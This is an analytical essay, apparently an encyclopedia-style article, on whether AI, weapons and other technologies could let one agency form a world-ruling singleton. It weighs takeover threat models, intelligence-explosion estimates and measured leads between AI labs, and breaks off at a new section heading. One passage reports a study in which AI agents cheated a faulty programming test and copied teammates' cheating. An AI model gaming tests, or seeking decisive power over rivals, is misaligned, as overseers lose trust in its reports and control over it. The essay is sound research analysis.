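# Technological mechanisms said to favor a singleton

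## What a singleton is and how to test whether a technology favors one

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Writers on the long-term future disagree about how likely such an order is, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI, surveillance or new weapons could lift one state, company or machine above all the others and keep it there.

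The strongest state in the world is not a singleton if a rival could still defeat or ignore it. Bostrom would not count a world government on Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within its reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once, as long as they were too far apart to affect one another.

The concept is broad within those limits. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans, or a human mind copied to a computer and enhanced until it took over the world. Bostrom also includes cases that look nothing like a government, such as a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values, or one in which everybody follows a moral code that enforces itself by rewarding its followers.

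A singleton could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might do little more than guarantee security, almost unnoticed. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on an online forum where people discuss AI risk, adds that a singleton need not support a civilization at all and might destroy one when it came to power.

Later writers often use the word more narrowly. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), an article for military readers, describes the singleton as something that "comprehensively manages everything for civilization" and mostly has in mind an AI. This is too narrow, because an agency that blocks every challenger, fixes the borders and collects the taxes already meets Bostrom's 2005 definition, even if it leaves everything else alone. Zweibelson also quotes a looser wording from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*,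 which defines a singleton by "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". A coordination problem is a situation, such as an arms race, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. An alliance might solve such problems for decades while its members kept their armies and their freedom to leave, so it would fit this wording but not the 2005 definition. The 2005 definition is better for judging claims about technology because it is stricter and easier to check.

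### The singleton hypothesis and the long trend

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question and thinks it more likely true than not. Because the hypothesis sets no deadline, nothing short of human extinction could refute it in the next century.

One of Bostrom's arguments is that people have organized into larger and larger political units over time, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now regional alliances and international institutions as well. If the sequence continues, it ends in a single unit. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a lecture published in 2005, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world held about half a million independent political units around 1500 BC, most of them villages. By the time of the lecture there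 were 193. Carneiro thought the end point was clearly the political unification of the world.

A fall from 500,000 to 193 over 3,500 years is a halving about every 310 years. At that pace, the count would take about another 2,300 years to reach one. Even if the trend is real and steady, it gives no reason to expect a singleton in this century or the next several.

The growth in the size of states has not been steady either. Lake and O'Mahony (2004), in *The Incredible Shrinking State*, found that the average size of states nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876 and then shrank over the twentieth century. Müller-Crepon, Girardin and Cederman (2023), in *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size*, also place the reversal toward the end of the nineteenth century. Using maps of state borders and ethnic settlement, they attribute it mainly to ethnic nationalism, which joined some states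 together but broke up more territory than it united. A century or so of shrinkage does not cancel several thousand years of growth, but it happened while the telegraph, radio and airplane were making it easier than ever to rule at a distance. That is a reason to be cautious about inferring the size of states from the technology of control.

Bostrom's version of the trend is partly consistent with this, since it includes international organizations, which multiplied while states shrank. Those organizations are evidence of growing cooperation, but none can stop a powerful member from defying it, so they are weak evidence for an agency that can block every threat to its supremacy.

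Bostrom's note also argues that support for a singleton might grow if people came to see that only a singleton could solve certain global problems. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He suggests that improved surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communication technologies and AI might make a singleton easier to create. He also thinks a singleton is a plausible result if a single agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with control over individual molecules). The agency could then use its superiority to keep others from catching up, a position he later called a decisive strategic advantage. He adds that cryptography, however, may hamper singletons that rely on strong central control.

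The list gives each technology a phrase or two without explaining how it would favor a singleton. It also mixes technologies that would help someone gain world power with those that would help a ruler keep it. A reliable lie detector would help a world ruler find plotters among the guards, but it would not make anyone a world ruler. A lead in nanotechnology might let one state dominate the others while doing little to keep its generals loyal. Judging a claim about any of these technologies requires asking which of the two it would help with, and who or what would do the rest.

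### Five links

A technology favors a singleton if it makes one more likely. For a singleton to form by one power rising above the rest, that power must get ahead, stay ahead, turn its lead into power over every rival, keep control at home, and let nobody escape its rule. At each step, the same technology may also work against a singleton by helping defenders, spreading to rivals (diffusion), or splitting power among more independent agencies (fragmentation).

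| Link | What the claim has to show | How the same technology can break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets ahead | One state or project gains a lead large enough to matter | Several groups reach the technology at about the same time |
| Stays ahead | The lead outlasts publication, trade, theft and independent discovery | Rivals copy or buy it faster than the leader improves it |
| Gains power over every rival | The leader can defeat or disarm even the strongest rival at a bearable cost | Defense becomes cheaper than attack |
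| Rules at home | Subjects, soldiers and officials keep obeying | Provinces, factions or conspirators gain the means to act alone |
| Lets nobody escape | No group can move or hide beyond reach and rebuild | New places to live or hide open up |

Carneiro's lecture shows why the last two rows belong in the table. The Kuikuru of central Brazil lived in an independent village of about 145 people, yet their farming yielded more per unit of land or labor than that of the Inca, who ruled an empire of some ten million. Villages fought each other in both Amazonia and Peru. On Carneiro's account, the outcomes differed because defeated villagers in Amazonia could clear new land elsewhere in the forest and live about as well as before. Farmers on the Peruvian coast lived in narrow valleys bounded by desert, mountains and sea. Once the land filled up, the losers had to stay and submit, and the winners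 built chiefdoms and then states. Carneiro's theory has had to make room for exceptions such as the Maya, whose land had no such sharp boundaries. Still, victory in war led to larger political units where it was hard for the losers to flee, rather than wherever villages fought.

Conquest also left the victor with people to govern. Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, left defeated chiefs in office because that was convenient. When a Spanish expedition arrived around 1560, one of them had stopped paying tribute and broken away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, replaced the chiefs he defeated with his own brothers and sons.

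Because the chain needs every link, moderate doubts add up. Suppose each link has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held. The chance that all five hold is then about 33 percent. If four links are 90 percent likely to hold and the fifth only 10 percent, the chance is under 7 percent, and making the four strong links certain would raise it only to 10 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The links also affect one another. A very long lead, for example, would be easier both to keep and to exploit, so multiplying five separate pessimistic guesses would understate the risk.

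By the same arithmetic, a technology can strengthen one link and still make a singleton less likely. Suppose an invention raises the chance that someone gets far ahead from 40 to 80 percent, but is so easy to copy that the chance of the leader staying ahead drops from 50 to 20 percent. The chance of both happening then falls from 20 to 16 percent. An advocate who considered only the first effect would wrongly conclude that the invention favors a singleton.

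If the major powers form a singleton by agreeing to pool their authority, none of them has to hold a lead or overpower the others, and perhaps none has to get ahead at all. The new authority would still have to govern and keep members from leaving, so the bottom two rows of the table apply to it in full.

### Concentration inside states and among them

The most common mistake in arguments that a technology favors a singleton is to confuse the concentration of power within states with its concentration among them. Suppose a continent has ten kingdoms, each with twenty lords who can defy their king from behind castle walls. If every king buys a weapon that knocks down castles, two hundred lords lose their partial independence, and power becomes far more concentrated within each kingdom. But the number of independent agencies at the top, which is the measure that matters for a singleton, is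 still ten. Each kingdom is also harder to conquer, because its king now controls its territory more completely.

Something close to this happened in western Europe after about 1450, as the historian William McNeill describes in *The Age of Gunpowder Empires, 1450-1800* (McNeill 2016, a reprint of a 1989 pamphlet). A weaker force behind stone walls could once hold out for weeks or months while the besiegers struggled to feed themselves. Heavy guns ended that advantage. The French king used them systematically from 1450, and English garrisons surrendered so quickly that the Hundred Years War was over in three years. By 1477 gunmakers had produced lighter guns on wheels that fired iron balls and could bring down the same walls in hours. Rulers who controlled such guns gained real sovereignty at home, and local powers that could not afford them lost their independence.

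Staying ahead was harder. The best gunmakers lived in the lands of the duke of Burgundy, the French king's main rival, and the mobile gun came out of an arms race between the two. When the duke, Charles the Bold, died in battle in 1477, the French king and the Habsburg heir divided his territories, and each gained some of the gunmakers. Rulers could also hire craftsmen from abroad. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, describes Flemish, German and Italian craftsmen marketing their services across Christendom and beyond. German and Hungarian founders cast the cannon that the Ottoman sultan used to breach the walls of Constantinople in 1453.

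Defense began to recover in 1500, when Florence attacked Pisa and battered its ring wall. The Pisans had piled up a bank of earth behind the threatened stretch and dug a ditch in front of the bank, and cannonballs sank into the soft soil and did little harm. Italian engineers developed this improvisation into the *trace italienne*, a system of low, earth-covered walls, wide ditches and projecting gun platforms, which they understood well by 1520. Charles V, who by 1519 had inherited or won Spain, much of the Low Countries and the imperial title, seemed to have a real chance of dominating western Europe, and his armies drove the French from the field in Italy. But in McNeill's judgment he came too late, because a beaten army could now withdraw into fortresses that guns would not quickly open. The period in which artillery might have united the region had lasted about seventy years at most,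 and only 23 years passed between the death of Charles the Bold and the siege of Pisa.

The new fortresses were expensive and needed even more big guns than the attackers did. They protected kings and rich cities but were of no use to a baron with one castle, so the nobles did not regain their old position. The same family of weapons could therefore centralize power within states while preserving the divisions between them. Peifer notes that even small states and rebellious provinces could hold out if they had money, modern walls, allies or favorable terrain, as the Swiss did against Burgundy and the Dutch against Spain.

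Statistics on the size of European states show the same pattern. According to Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, the mean area of a European state more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometers, but the median fell from roughly 15,000 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. A few very large states raised the mean, while hundreds of small principalities and cities survived. Abramson also found that small states survived better than large ones, with no detectable change during the centuries of gunpowder. He attributes this to money, which bought soldiers and cannon; in the fifteenth century, Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. The median gives a tiny German principality the same weight as France, so it is a poor measure of who could conquer whom. Still, neither the mean nor the median suggests that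 Europe was moving toward a single ruler.

In the Near East, Russia and India, by contrast, central authorities monopolized the new artillery and used it to build large empires. McNeill speculates that a single ruler might have done the same in western Europe by keeping the Burgundian gunmakers to himself for a generation. The outcome depended largely on whether the technology spread to rivals. Even where rulers did monopolize artillery, their empires were only regional, and the Ottoman, Safavid and Mughal empires existed side by side.

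How much of this the guns caused is debatable. Peifer holds that rulers had begun to pay for standing professional forces before gunpowder changed the battlefield, and that artillery sped up a process already under way. For example, Maximilian, the Habsburg heir who took his share of Burgundy in 1477, had some of the best gunmakers in Europe among his subjects when he became emperor in 1493. But he could make little use of their guns because he lacked the necessary officials and army.

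## Economies of scale in intelligence

Some writers think intelligence has economies of scale, meaning that a given amount of effort yields more in one large project than in ten small ones. The largest AI project would then tend to pull ahead, and its lead would help it grow further. These writers therefore expect AI to turn out differently from guns in western Europe. The craftsmen who made the best guns there could work for any ruler who paid them, and no ruler kept their skill to himself for long.

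### Training once and copying many times

A project that has trained one expert-level model already has the chips to run a great many copies of it. Developers train a large language model by having it predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and adjusting its parameters to reduce the errors. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, while running the finished model takes about two per parameter for each token it generates. Chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. That is about five million a second, enough for half a million copies generating ten tokens a second each. The real number would be lower but still large, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.

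A trained AI can be copied, whereas the thousandth human surgeon takes as long to train as the first. If one copy works out how to do a task, the developer can also add the solution to the next round of training, and every later copy will have it. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can do the whole job of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

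High fixed costs and cheap copies are also typical of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $1 for each unit of work it does, and customers want 5 billion units. One firm could supply them at an average cost of $2 per unit. Five firms that each trained their own model and split the market equally would average $6 per unit. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found significant economies of scale in the market for large AI models in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They also found economies of scope, because one general model can serve many different uses. They warned that one or a few firms could come to dominate the market, but also described fierce competition among the leaders.

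The cost advantage shrinks as the market grows. If customers want 100 billion units, the single firm's average cost is $1.05 and the five firms' is $1.25, a difference that a competitor with a slightly better model or loyal customers could easily overcome. Training costs have risen along with demand, so the market has not simply outgrown them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all still training frontier models in December 2026. Even a complete monopoly would not make a firm a singleton, because a government can tax it, regulate its prices or take over its data centers, as governments have often done with railways and electricity companies.

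### What a doubling of effort buys

A project that spends more on training gets a better model, but the model improves slowly as spending rises. Developers track the improvement with pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the computing power used, with an exponent of about 0.05.

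At that exponent, doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss (the part that better prediction could remove) by about 3.4 percent, since 2^−0.05 is about 0.966. Two equal projects that pooled their chips for one training run would get only this reduction. Ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by 11 percent, and halving it takes about a million times the compute.

A reduction in loss of a few percent may still matter a great deal, because nobody has a good theory of which abilities appear at which level of loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point when OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026. A slightly lower loss could let a model finish a valuable job that it used to fail.

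Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as the capability of the best models. A smaller project with better methods can therefore make up for some of a larger one's advantage in compute.

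Adding researchers brings diminishing returns too, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, they will test about 63 different ideas. With 200 researchers the number rises to about 87, so twice the staff tests only 37 percent more ideas. But duplication is also an argument for concentration, because a single project can assign each idea to one team, while rivals that keep secrets from each other cannot avoid repeating each other's failures.

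Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "labor" includes both humans and AI. Doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46 percent. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Under this formula, a large project is faster only in proportion to its size, and whether it beats several small projects depends on how much the small ones learn from each other.

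### When AI improves AI

If AI systems do a project's research, better software lets the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, who then improve the software again. Eth and Davidson call the runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion, because it could happen without new chips. Diminishing returns work against it, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

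If AI does all software research on a fixed number of chips, the pace of progress depends on r, the returns to that research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Progress keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so the time needed falls by 11 percent. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research, and the time needed rises by 35 percent even with the doubled workforce.

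| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed at r = 1.2 | Months needed at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Third | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| Sixth | 3.4 | 26.5 |
| All six | 27.5 | 85.8 |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total time stays under 55 months however many doublings there are. In theory, efficiency would therefore become infinite within that time. Real software has limits, so efficiency would have to level off eventually, but it might rise a very long way first.

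The value of r also determines whether a lead in capability grows or shrinks. If a rival follows the same path three months behind, the leader's software is at first about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's, whether r is 1.2 or 0.7. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, the ratio is 2.6 at r = 1.2 and 1.02 at r = 0.7. An intelligence explosion would thus turn a constant lead in months into a growing lead in capability. At r = 1.2, however, the growth is gradual, and a ratio of 2.6 between two otherwise equal projects is not clearly decisive.

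Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson compared software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put r above 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson's summary of the paper gives about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so they are not independent evidence.

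Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, finds that such estimates are probably somewhat too high. Many improvements in AI software help large models more than small ones. Companies have been scaling up their training runs for years, so an improvement discovered on a small run looks more valuable when applied to a much larger one. With a fixed stock of chips, that extra benefit would disappear. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, because companies likely measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time.

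Even a modest correction could matter, however, because the central estimate is close to 1. In Davidson's hypothetical example, efficiency improves about 3.3-fold in a year by the usual method and 2.5-fold with training compute held constant. The lower figure means about a quarter fewer doublings, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to make the correction properly.

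Eth and Davidson discuss two further obstacles: a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI may take months. They expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so that progress could keep accelerating. O’Shei (2026), by contrast, argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster researchers mostly create a longer queue for the computers. In Tadepalli's formula, if software gains multiply labor but don't make experiments more efficient, a doubling of labor counts as only 0.55 of a doubling of effort. An r of 1.2 then behaves like 0.66, and progress slows. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs.

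### AI research done by AI in 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI already does. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success depended strongly on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

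These are real tasks rather than benchmark problems, which makes them better evidence than most. But researchers decide what to hand over, so the success rate may not apply to the work they keep for themselves. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range also needed at least one human intervention. The success rate doesn't show how much faster the company makes discoveries, either. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's available compute had also grown substantially by September, which makes it hard to tell how much of a rise in experiments came from the agents.

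*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared such internal data with benchmark-based forecasts. In one extrapolation, the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the task length implied by OpenAI's internal data, which would be about 12 minutes. Matching the models more carefully still left a 33-fold gap. The true gap could be smaller because some of the tasks people gave the agents may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

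METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research in November 2026. According to O'Shei, METR found that the company's overall progress in capabilities had doubled in speed over a year, and staff informally reported becoming twelve times as productive. Anthropic had METR redact much of the most informative evidence, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that companies whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computers for their experiments. The two reported figures also seem to fit together poorly, since the formula implies that twelve times the labor, with compute fixed, should nearly quadruple the speed of software progress. Staff may have overestimated their own gains, as people often do.

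There is also evidence that the models themselves are improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and a third colleague (2026), analyzes OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models released since 2022, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. It fits two straight lines to the data and finds a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. By the calculation Raschka describes, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and by 17 percent a year afterward.

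It is much less clear whether AI researchers caused the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused compute all at once. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation, but also that the code sample was small and the models did not all split text into tokens the same way. Broader capability indexes show no matching break. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

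AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments. *Tastybench toward measuring research taste in LLM* describes good judgment about experiments as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from each one. If AI systems learned twice as much from each unit of experimental compute as human researchers do, the effect would be like doubling that compute, and by Tadepalli's formula software progress would be about 37 percent faster. Such AI would add more than labor, and the queue for computers that O'Shei describes would hold it back less.

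### One project or a trading economy

AI research could accelerate enormously without producing a singleton if the gains spread across many projects. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a blog in 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both thought that machine intelligence could make the economy grow far faster than it ever had. They disagreed about whether one project might go from a small share of the world's resources to control of nearly everything before others could respond.

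Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might pull far ahead of the others. A machine that improved its own design would use the better design to find the next improvement, much as a nuclear reaction grows once each fission sets off slightly more than one other. He also pointed to human evolution, in which a brain a few times larger than a chimpanzee's, with some changes in its organization, made humans vastly more capable. He thought the gains would stay with one project because it could keep its insights secret and because AI systems with different designs could not easily exchange parts of their minds.

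Hanson replied that innovation has mostly come from many small improvements, spread across an economy whose members trade and copy from each other. Farming and industry each greatly sped up growth, but neither led to a single farm or factory controlling the world. Hanson's best example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to get better at developing further tools. The team did not outgrow the rest of the computer industry, which adopted its ideas. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the work and did not change the human brains that did most of it.

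Since then, the evidence has favored each of them on different points. Modern AI systems came from huge training runs on a large part of humanity's writing, at companies with thousands of employees and many suppliers, which looks more like Hanson's picture than like a small team with a secret. But Hanson had expected progress to require a great deal of specialized content, and a fairly simple general design turned out to work for language, mathematics and programming. AI can also now do part of the research that Engelbart's tools left to people.

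The speed advantage of a merged project depends on how much separate projects learn from each other. Suppose one merged project makes ten units of progress a month, and ten separate projects make one unit each without duplicating any work. If they keep all their secrets, each advances a tenth as fast as the merged project would. If each learns half of what the other nine discover, each advances by 5.5 units a month, a little over half as fast. If they share everything, each advances as fast as the merged project would.

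A comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that important methods reach rivals after a delay. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger observed that OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's jump, it would be odd for OpenAI to have made a jump of about the same size before coding agents were good enough to help much. A simpler explanation is that both companies learned to train reasoning models at scale, about a year apart. The data are too sparse to rule out a contribution from AI assistance.

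Hanson's argument also has an older root in the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine in a factory is idle, and that no central planner could collect it all. An AI project faces a version of this problem. Even if it copies its model a million times, every copy starts without local knowledge, such as why a certain customer distrusts a certain supplier. This may partly explain the gap Naam found between benchmarks and everyday work. But if its customers allow it, a company whose AI works in a million offices may be able to gather more local knowledge than any planner Hayek had in mind.

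### Copies that fail together

Workers that are identical copies of one model also share its weaknesses. If three independent code reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it in one case out of a thousand. Three copies of the same model, reading the same code with the same instructions, may all miss it nearly 10 percent of the time.

Mistakes can also spread from one copy to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which 20,111 AI agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated by doing so. In teams, 94 percent cheated when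 they saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, compared with 4 percent when they saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12 percent.

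None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating would start and spread in a company's ordinary work. The results also varied greatly by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the models may rank differently in other settings.

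Relying on a single model makes the result more extreme in either direction. In this experiment, a project that ran only copies of a model like Claude Opus 5.5 would have had no cheating, while one that ran only the most susceptible model would have had it almost everywhere. Ten projects with ten different models would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time, and a rival could use the leader's mistake to catch up. A leader could reduce the danger by running several different models that check each other, but it would have to pay for training more than once and would lose part of the saving that made one large project attractive.

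## How quickly rivals catch up

A rival can exploit a leader's mistake only if it is close behind. Estimates of how far ahead the best AI developers are range from under two months to almost three years, largely because people measure different things.

### Ways to measure a lead

The most common way to measure a rival's lag is to count the days between the release of its new model and the release of the first leading model that did equally well on the same tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon released Ergo, the best American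 open-weight model, on December 1, and its score of 323 put it 175 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so these figures show no clear trend.

The measured lag depends on which date is used. Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the company itself was only 52 days behind. Between releases, the lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day. By December 3 it was 93 days, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin had predicted that an open model would reach the frontier that day.

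The choice of tests affects the measured gap even more. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about two months behind the best American ones. On CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests, it was about eight months behind. V4 Pro solved 96 percent of one set of competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99 percent. On an unpublished test of translating software into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

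Once models have nearly solved a test, a better model can't score much higher than the rest. Developers may also train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found across 17 benchmarks that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap of "around 3 percent" in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) could therefore mean that the models are nearly equal or only that the tests were easy. Tests also go out of date. SemiAnalysis scored DeepSeek V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5 in December 2024, but by then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models.

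A model can be close behind overall but far behind in one ability. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's engine, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the American models did so in 20 attempts on average. Such abilities matter more to the risk of world domination than an average score does. They can also improve quickly. Three months later, Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) listed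 software security among the strengths of K3's successor.

Comparisons of release dates leave out models that the leader has built but not released. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so a comparison by release date misses almost four months of its lead. Followers also hold models back, so release dates give the true gap only if both sides wait equally long.

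The lag looks far longer when measured by computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. OpenAI had used more than three times as many for GPT-4, which came out 34 months earlier. Yet K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's capability index and GPT-4 scored 126, because developers had learned to get much more capability from each operation.

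The gap is different again when measured by use across the economy. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), a small fraction of what OpenAI earned. Revenue understates the use of open-weight models, because anyone can run them without paying the developer, but it helps pay for the next round of chips. The newsletter Interconnects also argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make older tasks cheap.

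*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open models' lag behind closed ones in hacking was shrinking. The open model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before it, whereas the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute does not treat this as a forecast, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

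| Source | What is compared | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, on the day of release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General index, on the day of release | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Tests in five fields, some unpublished | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
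| Epoch AI | Computing power used in training | Kimi K2.5 | More than 34 months |

The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so people often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and America. But among open-weight models, the leading Chinese one is about three months ahead of the leading American one. Open weights are a problem for a would-be singleton whoever publishes them. Any government or company with enough chips can run K3.1 Pro, so the leader faces dozens of potential rivals that are at most a few months behind on general tests.

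### How AI spreads

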